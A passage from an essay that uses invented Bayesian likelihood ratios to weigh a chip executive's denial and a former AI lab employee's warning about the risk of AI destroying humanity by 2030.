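Huang and Coxon were both talking about the end of the decade, so the same listener can weigh both on the same question. Suppose this listener starts with a 1% probability that AI will destroy humanity by the end of 2030. The figures that follow are again invented, and readers can substitute their own.

Huang is in a good position to know how many chips AI companies are buying, but not whether they can control what they build with them. The listener might guess that a chip executive would publicly deny the danger 95% of the time if it weren't real, and 85% of the time if it were. Huang's denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers the listener's probability that the danger is real from 1% to 0.9%. That is still nine times the 0.1% that the ordinary person in the earlier example would accept. Huang could give the listener more evidence by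 publishing an argument that specialists could check, or by saying how likely he thinks smaller disasters are before 2030.

Coxon's statement is mainly about what his colleagues believe, and he is a good witness to that. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, and he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Hubinger confirmed his account while still employed at Anthropic. Listeners can be nearly certain that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely fear it.

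Their fear doesn't prove that the danger is real. These companies attract people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they might well employ frightened people even if there were nothing to fear. Suppose we would hear a warning like Coxon's 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning would then multiply the odds of danger by 1.5, raising the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. The money Coxon gave up makes little difference to this estimate, because it shows that he is sincere, which the listener already believes.

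After hearing both men, the listener's estimate is about 1.3%. A listener who started at 0.01% would now be at 0.013%, well below the ordinary person's threshold, and one who started at 10% would be at 13%. These listeners differ because of arguments and test results they had weighed beforehand. Huang offered no evidence of his own for 0%, and Coxon, as Marcus points out, hadn't yet explained how AI would kill everyone.
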